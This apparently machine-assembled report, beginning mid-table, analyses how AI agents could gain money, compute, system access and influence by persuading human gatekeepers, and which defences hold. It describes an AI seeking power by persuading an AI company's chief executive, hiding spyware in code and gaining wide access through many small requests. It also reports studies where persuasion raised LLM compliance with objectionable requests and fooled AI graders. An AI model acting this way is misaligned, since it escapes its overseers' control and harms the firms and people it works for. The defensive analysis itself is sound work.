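| Money | None in its own name | A budget or payment account | The legal right to own it |
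| Votes | None | Members or employees who vote | A vote of its own |
| Future jobs | None | Posts at the principal's firm | A firm of its own |

If an agent's principal had donated to campaigns, the agent could easily and truthfully put the word "donor" in every email it sent. An agent could plausibly offer jobs too. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that manages a small shop in San Francisco and hires its employees. An agent with that power could offer work to a gatekeeper's relative, though the shop's owners would pay the wages.

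The letters sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them show that an agent could also fake what it lacks. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist, who has to see the same officials again next year. An agent working under an invented name has no reputation to lose, so it is more dangerous to believe, but an experienced official also has a good reason to ignore it. An agent working openly for a firm puts the firm's reputation at risk, so the firm has a reason to supervise it.

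### What the law lets an agent own

American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). An agent therefore can't own property or hold a bank account, and any money it controls belongs to somebody else. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to prevent AI systems from being recognised as legal persons. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would also bar them from owning financial accounts or serving as company directors or managers.

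These laws change little for now, because AI systems didn't have such rights before. They mainly stop judges from granting those rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature and too categorical. AI Frontiers points out that the four laws already in force don't settle whether an AI may run a company, which is a legal person and can own property.

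Delaware, where more than two-thirds of *Fortune* 500 companies are registered, may test this. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a new type of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company. According to Fortune (2026), an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and at the agent's direction the company could hold property, take on debts and sue. One person or organisation, called the member, would have to keep the company adequately funded. A member that failed to do this, or used the company for fraud, would become liable for the company's debts.

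The draft includes other safeguards. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that a committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would oversee the companies. Each company would have to tell everyone it dealt with that it was a supervised test entity, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. But under the draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies submit to regulators, so outsiders might find it hard to check how well the supervision worked.

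By 19 November 2026 nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature, where it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor in October to request documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

Even under the Delaware draft, the agent would own nothing. But control matters more than ownership to a gatekeeper, because an agent that can direct a company's payments can spend money it doesn't own.

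Lobbying law leaves a different gap. According to Bertrand and colleagues, individuals must register as federal lobbyists if they are paid to lobby for more than 20% of their working time and contact politicians more than once in a quarter. An AI agent is not an individual in this sense and is not paid, so it has no duty to register. If a firm's agent did all the research, drafting and emailing, and no employee spent more than 20% of their time on lobbying, then on a literal reading the firm could lobby heavily without any registered lobbyists.

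### Raising money

An agent that wanted its own money could start with donors, who can give without asking for anything back. The main difficulty would be getting their attention, which Truth Terminal managed only because a rich patron happened to find it.

Investors read proposals, but they want a share of a business or a promise of repayment. An agent can't sell shares in itself or sign for a loan, so it would need a legal entity. Delaware's draft would provide one, but with only a single member. An investor would apparently have to either lend to the company or become that member, which would mean taking responsibility for its funding and becoming the agent's principal.

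Bank staff are harder to persuade because they have less discretion. Since 2003, federal rules have required American banks to verify the identity of new customers. A clerk can't waive those rules, and an AI agent has no identity to verify. Claw Times reports that an agent called Manfred formed a company and opened an insured bank account in May 2026, with no human directing it at any step. The claim comes from the developer of the service that Manfred used, who has an interest in making it. Even if it is accurate, the account belongs to the company, and the tax form that Manfred filed has to name a responsible individual.

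### Getting compute

A cloud provider already wants to sell compute, so an agent doesn't need to persuade it of much. The agent needs a way to pay and a customer's identity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of the customers who train powerful AI models. The November 2026 export rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips gives data centres another reason to check who their customers are.

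Both measures could obstruct an AI agent that posed as a foreign company or worked for a hidden Chinese buyer, though neither was designed to stop AI agents. But an agent using its employer's account would easily pass an identity check, because the customer is real and pays its bills.

Such an agent has to persuade only the budget holder, who already reads its requests. Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that the agent would do best to find a manager who already wants the project to grow and write the case for her to take to the finance department. She would then do the persuading, using contacts the agent doesn't have.

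At that step the agent has no independent evidence to offer, and the finance department can insist on some. The firm's budget also limits how much the agent can obtain. A manager may be able to approve $10,000 a month, but the compute needed to train a leading AI model costs far more, and a purchase of that size would normally involve senior executives and lawyers on both sides.

### Getting access

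When an employer gives an agent permission to read files, send messages or make payments, the gatekeeper is usually whoever owns the system. Sometimes the agent needs only a plausible reason to ask. For example, an agent preparing accounts might say that it can't finish without the payroll folder. The request may be reasonable, and unlike a request for a larger cloud budget, it produces no bill, so the finance department has no reason to look at it.

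Wider powers require approval from other people. The owner of a folder can let the agent read it, but only an administrator can let the agent create new accounts, and a security team may also have to agree. In this case the agent has no task that needs so much power, but it could try to gain it through a series of small requests to different people, each of whom sees only one request.

Access can also give an agent what it lacks on the other routes. A manager's inbox contains her contacts and lets the agent write in her name. Internal records contain information that no outsider has, and a payment system holds money. An agent that wanted resources for its own purposes would therefore do well to ask for access first.

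### Would a slight edge be enough?

An AI might avoid most of these gatekeepers by winning over one very powerful person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about future systems far more capable than humans, suggests the head of an AI company. The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who believed that the market for power is mostly efficient. The friend's view was that people notice when somebody is gaining power by unusual means and push back, so easy ways to gain it don't last.

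The essay's response is that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all overcame such resistance. Luck helped them, but an AI could rely less on luck by waiting for a crisis, supporting several ambitious people at once and concentrating on those who made progress. The heads of AI companies should be easier to persuade than most, because people who expect AI to go badly rarely end up in the job, and because people are biased towards things they helped create. They would also be very useful to an AI, because their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, in which a hostile system could hide spyware, and their chatbots could look for more helpers among hundreds of millions of users.

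The claim about sympathetic executives is plausible, and research on lobbying makes it more so. If the head of the company already wanted to give its models more freedom, the AI could write the plan, answer the objections and draft the announcement without first having to change the executive's mind. It would also have access to internal records, a history of good work and the executive's attention, which agents elsewhere struggle to get.

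The essay's evidence that people are easy to manipulate is weaker. It relies on users who became delusional after long conversations with chatbots and who, by the essay's own account, are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases don't show that an AI can lead a chosen person to a chosen decision. There is better evidence from studies in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert persuaders, but these involved short chats with strangers, and most of the effect faded within months. The effect would have less time to fade between conversations if an executive consulted the same system every day.

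A company's board is supposed to catch a chief executive's bad decisions, but its power is limited. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Boards also get much of their information from the executives they supervise. If the AI drafted the board's papers, it could influence both the chief executive and the board. But the OpenAI episode shows how much a chief executive depends on employees. To hide spyware in a product, the AI would have to get it past engineers and security reviewers as well as the chief executive.

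Suppose a plan needs five people to agree, and each decides independently. A persuader with a 50% chance of convincing each person will get all five to agree in $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$ of attempts. Raising that chance to 60% more than doubles the success rate, to $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$, but the plan still usually fails. Over ten independent attempts, the better persuader would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once, which is why the essay recommends supporting several people.

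The argument therefore depends on whether the attempts and the decisions are independent. If one failure puts everyone on guard, as the friend expected, there may be no second attempt. But if the head of the company can overrule the other four people, the AI has to persuade only one person.

Rival companies would gain from exposing a competitor whose AI had too much influence. But they can rarely see what happens inside one another, and competition pushes executives to hand work to AI before checking it properly. One commenter on the essay hoped that persuasive AI would spread influence more evenly if everybody had it, while another expected the owners of the most expensive machines to keep it for themselves.

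Competing advisers look more useful, since people in the debate experiments judged better when they heard both sides. An executive could put the AI's plan to a sceptical colleague or to another company's model. This works only if the executive really wants an answer, and an executive who already agrees with the AI has the least reason to ask.

So a slight edge could be enough to win one important decision from a sympathetic executive. Keeping control of a company would take many more decisions, made by people who have different interests and would see some of the results. Another commenter asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed humans to run the world. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe and speed up the production of robots. It would also have to win over customers, suppliers and governments to do that.

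## Which defences held, and how AI persuasion tests them

An AI that persuaded the head of a company would still need approval from many other people, most of whom have some defence against bad requests. The table compares the defences in the nine cases.

| Case | Resource | Gatekeeper | What applicants offered | Hard for the gatekeeper to check | Main defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
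| 2004 tax holiday | Lower tax rate | US Congress | Lobbying, a promise of jobs | Whether jobs would follow | Inertia, outside cost estimates | Passed in 2004, repeat failed by 2012 |
| Three drug applications | Permission to sell | FDA, then Medicare for payment | Studies, pressure, joint analysis | Untested harms and benefits | Burden of proof, second gate | One withdrawn, two approved; Medicare limited payment for aducanumab |
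| Boeing 737 MAX | Approval with little pilot training | FAA | Briefings, staff to do the checking | Changes to MCAS | Delegated review | Approved, then two crashes |
| Base closures and audits | Local bases, public money | Congress, auditors | Pleas, spending reports | Military value, actual spending | All-or-nothing vote, random audit | Bases closed, theft and corruption fell |
| Nvidia's chips | Export licences | US officials and the President | Arguments, access, revenue | Use of the chips in China | Review by four departments | Some sales allowed, other routes closed |
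| Machine-written letters | Favourable rules | Agencies, boards, legislators | Apparent public support | Who sent the letters | Weighing content over volume | Mixed, with influence hard to prove |
| 2026 experiments | Agreement, small donations | Paid participants | Facts and arguments | Which claims were false | Individual vigilance | AI beat experts, but most of the effect faded |
| AI fundraisers | Donations, a grant | Donors | A good cause, entertainment | How much humans had helped | Freedom to ignore the request | One large grant, small charity totals |
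| July 2026 incident | A change to public software | Volunteer maintainer | Code, invented supporters | Who the contributors were | Individual vigilance, testing the code | Refused |

Most of these cases attracted attention because something unusual happened, so counting the wins in the last column doesn't show how often each defence works. But several of the refusals depended on information from someone other than the applicant, such as a letter in a medical journal, an official cost estimate or a student's test of the code. Such information isn't always enough, since Congress passed the 2004 tax holiday against independent advice.

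### Burden of proof and inertia

Thalidomide stayed off the American market because the burden of proof was on its maker, but the same rule did not prevent an unsupported sentence from appearing on OxyContin's label. With aducanumab, the FDA accepted an easier kind of proof. These cases show how the rule can fail, but they are too few to estimate how often it does.

AI weakens the rule most where the proof is good writing. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models spread, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted who would finish the job, but it stopped predicting this once language models could write the same text for workers.

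The researchers then simulated a market in which applications revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were about as well off as before because average wages fell by 5%. A grant agency would have no similar saving, since weak proposals do not cost less to fund.

AI makes persuasive text easier to write, but easier writing doesn't lower the cost of a clinical trial or change how much gravel is in a road. Making applicants prove their claims therefore remains useful if the gatekeeper asks for evidence that is hard to fake and comes from a source the applicant doesn't control.

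Inertia has broader statistical support, since policy stayed the same on most of the lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. An AI agent can wear inertia down with little effort by repeating its request every month. Inertia also protects a gatekeeper only when silence means refusal. In export licensing, where a department's silence counts as consent, an applicant could flood the department with paperwork and get some requests past it because nobody had time to read them.

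### When asking costs almost nothing

Suppose an agent sends requests to $n$ gatekeepers, and each approves with probability $p$, whatever the others decide. The chance of at least one approval is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each request independently has a 2% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 requests has a $1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. Each gatekeeper may still reasonably feel safe, because they turn down 98% of requests. A person making the same requests might give up after the first dozen refusals.

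Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) points out that many institutions relied on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they received. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, though it later reopened. American federal courts cannot stop accepting lawsuits in the same way. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that lawsuits filed without a lawyer have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, and that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text.

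Judging comments by their content rather than their number is a sound rule, but the evidence that officials follow it is mixed. Mass comments did not sway the FCC in 2017, but mass emails may have swayed the air-quality board in Southern California. The rule also doesn't stop a single letter from persuading its reader, and someone still has to read every letter.

A limit on applications directly restricts the number of attempts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) found evidence that AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. From September 2025, it accepted only six a year from each lead investigator (NIH, 2025). If each application had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 55% with 40 applications and 11% with six. Such a limit works only if the gatekeeper knows who is applying. NIH deals with named scientists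 at known institutions, but a software maintainer may be unable to tell whether ten contributors are one agent.

### Why a second approval must be independent

Now suppose that each request needs two approvals, and the second reviewer decides independently, also approving 2% of requests. Both approve with probability $p^2$, or 0.04%, so the chance of getting at least one request through is

$$1-(1-p^2)^n = 1-0.9996^{100} \approx 4\%$$

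A second reviewer who trusts the first gives much less protection. If the second agrees with probability $r$ whenever the first has approved, the formula becomes

$$1-(1-pr)^n$$

With $r = 0.5$, the agent's chance of success is $1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. The second reviewer still rejects half of what the first lets through, but most of the benefit of adding that reviewer is lost. Even at $r = 0.1$, the agent succeeds 18% of the time.

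Making the reviewers independent matters more here than making them harder to persuade. If training halved the first reviewer's approval rate to 1%, but the second still agreed half the time, the agent would succeed 39% of the time. Two independent reviewers with no extra training would reduce its chance of success to 4%. They would still fail against unlimited attempts, since 1,000 requests would raise that chance to 33%.

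Two people can complete a required check without checking independently. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. The hospital's records would still have shown two signatures for these checks, but they did not significantly reduce errors.

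Laboratory studies also suggest that simply adding people does not reliably reduce bribery. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found more corruption when groups made the decisions than when individuals did, among both bribe-givers and bribe-takers. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Players in these games share the proceeds, so a second person may have the same motive as the first.

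Medicare's decision on aducanumab is better evidence for a second gate, though it is only one case. The departments that review chip exports are less independent of one another than Medicare was of the FDA.

An AI agent can easily send both reviewers a consistent story, and can adapt it to what each cares about. Changing the records they hold or what they stand to lose would be much harder. A firm can protect the reviewers' advantage by having the finance department look at the job queue before hearing the manager's opinion.

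### Audits, package votes and delegated review

Random audits have the strongest evidence of any of these defences, because the checks were assigned at random, by researchers in Indonesia and India and by a public lottery in Brazil. AI agents can weaken audits by making many more requests. Auditors who can examine ten requests a month will cover 10% of 100 requests but only 0.1% of 10,000. The firm must therefore audit more requests as its agents make more, or limit how many they can make.

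The base closures are fairly good evidence that all-or-nothing votes work. AI should weaken this defence less than most, because members of Congress cannot take one base off the list, however many letters an agent writes about it. The agent would do better to approach the officials who draw up the list. The rule is also impractical for everyday requests, which arrive one at a time.

Delegated review saves the gatekeeper work, but it protects against persuasion only if the reviewers do not depend on the applicant. The 737 MAX shows how badly delegated review can fail, and the Gujarat experiment shows how much independent auditors can improve it. AI makes it more tempting to rely on review that isn't independent, because an agent can produce a complete risk assessment of its own request in seconds. A busy manager will find it easier to correct that assessment than to write her own, but she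 will then consider only the risks the agent chose to include.

### The Arup fraud and call-back checks

Individual vigilance stopped the harmful code in July 2026, but it is unreliable when attempts are frequent. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an eight-month trial in which a large healthcare organisation sent more than 19,500 employees simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. In the median exercise, 10% of staff clicked the link, but more than 56% clicked at least once during the trial. The first formula gives a similar figure, 57%, for eight attempts that each have a 10% chance of success.

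In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video meeting with fake versions of the financial officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post, and the firm lost HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

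The fraud needed less technical skill than faking a live conversation would have. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that does not name the firm, says police believed the fraudsters had made the meeting in advance from public videos of the officer. The employee received instructions in the meeting but had no real exchange with anyone on the screen. The fraudsters then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message.

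A call-back check is a standard precaution against such frauds. Before paying, the clerk telephones the supposed requester on a number from the firm's own records, never one from the message. The fraudster may control the email account and the video, but probably not that telephone. Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. A call before the first transfer would probably have saved the whole sum, and one later in the week could still have saved part of it.

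Hong Kong's police also advise people to test a caller by asking questions or having them turn their head. Those tests should become less useful as AI gets better at producing live video and conversation, whereas a call-back does not depend on spotting a fake. Call-backs work best when they are required for every payment above a certain size, because an employee who is no longer suspicious will see no reason to make an optional call.

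A call-back confirms who made a request but doesn't check whether the request is sensible. If an AI agent has convinced the real financial officer, honestly or not, she will confirm the payment. One fraud is also not enough evidence to tell how many others such checks would prevent.

### AI systems as gatekeepers

An institution facing thousands of machine-written requests may want an AI system to judge them, though applicants can persuade AI systems too. An AI reviewer can read every request, work all night and apply the same criteria to the last application as to the first. Applicants also can't influence it by offering to advance its career.

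*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, on three models from different companies. In 126,000 conversations, the models were asked for help they were supposed to refuse, either with one of the techniques or in a similar request without it. The techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Getting the model to agree to a smaller request first was one of the most effective, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. A budget reviewer with the same weakness would be vulnerable to an agent that started with small requests.

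The models were smaller reasoning models, and they resisted persuasion better than the older model in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), whose compliance rose from 33% to 72%. The earlier study included easier requests, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

AI judges have shown a similar weakness, although judging an application is a different task from refusing a dangerous request. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to mathematics answers. All 14 models tested as judges were susceptible, and they often gave inflated scores to wrong answers. Rhetoric should be easy to ignore in mathematics, because the wording has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

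In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's offices, handling small amounts of real money. It kept giving customers generous deals, so the researchers added a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than adding the chief executive. Newer models might be stricter, but a fixed procedure would still help them.

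A model from another company might not give an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a reason to expect $r$ in the approval formula to be well above $p$, although the 60% is not $r$ itself, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

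If 100 institutions used the same AI reviewer, their decisions would no longer be independent either. An agent would be less likely to find one lenient gatekeeper among many strict ones, but wording that worked at one institution would probably work at all of them. An applicant could also buy access to the same model and privately test thousands of versions of an application before submitting anything, which is rarely possible with human officials.

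AI is safer in a supporting role, where it sorts applications, groups similar arguments and finds claims that need checking. For the cloud budget, an ordinary program could read the length of the job queue and compare it with a fixed limit. The agent's email would not affect the result, provided the agent cannot change the queue.

### What strong gates cost

Every extra check also stops some good requests. If two independent reviewers each approve 80% of the requests that deserve approval, only 64% get through both. The FDA's caution similarly delays useful drugs from reaching patients. A firm that makes every agent wait a week for computing time may lose more from unfinished work than it saves by preventing waste.

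People may also skip a check that takes too much time. Zhao and colleagues describe a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns where double-checking of drug calculations fell from 79% to 5% after the unit introduced new training and a standard procedure for giving medicines. This was mainly because a second nurse was often unavailable and staff did not want to interrupt busy colleagues. An American children's hospital did better by building its check into a pause that staff already took before each procedure. Two-person checks of infusion pumps rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four errors with no meaningful delay.

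Strong gates tend to favour applicants the gatekeeper already knows. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also studied Freelancer.com, where a new tool wrote tailored cover letters for some workers. After its launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply strengthened by 22%. Relying more on reputation is sensible when letters take little effort to write, but it makes it harder for good newcomers to get a first job. A post on Schneier on Security predicts that magazines wanting only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust, which would also make it harder for new writers to get published. Reputation also doesn't protect against an attacker who, like Jia Tan, is patient enough to build one.

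Similar AI reviewers could reject the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling similar jobs, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but a good candidate whom the models misjudged would have had few other employers to try.

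These drawbacks are a reason to keep the strongest checks for decisions that are hard to reverse. A firm could let its agent spend up to $2,000 a month without asking, and require a manager to look at the job queue before approving more. It could require a second, independent approval only for large payments and new access to its systems.
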